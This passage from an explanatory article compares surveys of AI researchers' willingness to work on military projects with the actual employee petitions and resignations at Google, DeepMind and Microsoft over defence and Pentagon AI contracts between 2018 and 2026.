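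Respondents' views on autonomous weapons partly explain the result. Among those who answered both questions, the team's regression predicts a support score for Google's decision of about 1.3 (on a scale from −2 to 2) for someone strongly opposed to weapons research and 0.4 for someone neutral about it. Even respondents with no objection to autonomous weapons tended to mildly favour the decision.

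### Surveys of people closer to defence contracts

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran its own survey in 2019 to find out whether protests like the one at Google were typical of the industry. Its report, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), takes its title from two respondents' reasons for accepting or refusing Pentagon work. Among 160 AI professionals in the United States, 38% felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded project, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. According to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), the chance to do cutting-edge research on hard problems attracted them most.

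CSET asked about Pentagon projects in general, whereas the GovAI survey asked about specific kinds of military work. Opposition in the GovAI survey ranged from 14% for logistics to 74% for autonomous weapons, so an overall figure near the lower end is plausible. CSET also varied the project's purpose in an experiment, and respondents were more willing to do humanitarian work than battlefield work.

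CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares these results with a 2021 survey by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. RAND's 1,178 respondents included software engineers at large technology companies and at defence contractors. Most were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force without supervision. Of CSET's own respondents, 59% chose causing harm as the most convincing reason to refuse Pentagon work. The next most common reason was lack of control over matters such as the project's aims and what the researchers could publish.

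The CSET and RAND surveys had extremely low response rates (1.4% and 1.1%), so their exact percentages deserve little confidence. The agreement between RAND's 71% and GovAI's 74% is partly coincidence, since one question was about being comfortable with a use and the other about supporting research. Still, large majorities of both groups, which were chosen differently, objected to machines that kill without supervision. All three surveys were done by 2021, before the Pentagon's current contracts with AI companies.

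### From intentions to actions

Stated intentions generally predict behaviour, but not closely. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments and found that a medium-to-large change in people's intentions led to only a small-to-medium change in what they did.

In the protest against Project Maven, as in the survey, many more people were willing to sign a petition than to resign. More than 3,000 Google employees signed the petition, which newspapers were reporting by early April 2018. That was about 4% of the roughly 85,000 people Google's parent company then employed. About a dozen resigned, according to press reports. The 4% is not directly comparable to the 45% of survey respondents who said they would sign a petition, because most of the company's employees were not machine learning researchers and Maven was not an autonomous weapon.

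The petition also worked. Google announced in June that it would let the contract lapse, and soon afterwards published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Respondents took the survey little more than a year later, when an employee could reasonably believe that protest would change a company's decisions.

That belief has become harder to hold. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Microsoft did stop supplying certain cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense that September, after The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft employees had protested for months, but the company had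 dismissed several of them and credited the newspaper's reporting for its decision.

In 2026 the dispute moved to classified work for the Pentagon. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a reprinted Washington Post story, reports that the Pentagon cut off Anthropic in February after the company asked for a contract clause against using its technology for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The two sides went to court, and OpenAI signed a deal for classified work soon after the cutoff. In April more than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, asked their chief executive to refuse all classified work, because Google would have no way of knowing what the military did with its AI.

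Google signed a classified agreement the same day, according to Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest as Google Signs $200 Million Secret Pentagon AI Warfare*. The reported terms allow any lawful use, but exclude autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance without human oversight. They give Google no veto over the government's lawful decisions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, named eight companies with such agreements on 1 May.

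Some employees did leave. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) describes the departure of a Google director who called the decision "unavoidable". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over DeepMind's military contracts. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report based on interviews with several people who had left DeepMind or were about to. Motives are not always so clear, as Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes not only an "employee revolt" over defence work at DeepMind but also missed deadlines and a struggle to keep leading researchers.

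These numbers are far below what one would expect from the survey. Google's parent company had about 190,000 employees by late 2025, so the 600 signatures came from about 0.3% of the workforce, compared with 4% in 2018. The share at DeepMind must have been much higher, but only a handful of resignations are known.

The 31%, however, were asked about an employer that had decided to research autonomous weapons, while the reported terms of Google's contract exclude weapons without human oversight. The surveillance question is a closer comparison, and only 11% said they would resign or threaten to in that case. Even 11% is probably well above the share who have done so, though private threats would not appear in the news.

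Protest has also become less attractive. In 2018 an engineer who disliked Maven could hope that Google would withdraw, and could find another leading laboratory without Pentagon contracts. Now that eight companies have signed up, an engineer who resigns may have little effect on the military's access to AI and may struggle to find such a laboratory. Foreign researchers whose visas depend on their jobs risk losing their visas as well as their salaries.

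In 2019, respondents most often said they would avoid the project. Nobody outside the companies can count how many people have done so, because an engineer can ask for a transfer or turn down a recruiter without signing anything or speaking to a reporter. If many researchers did this, the Pentagon's suppliers would mainly notice that they had trouble finding staff.
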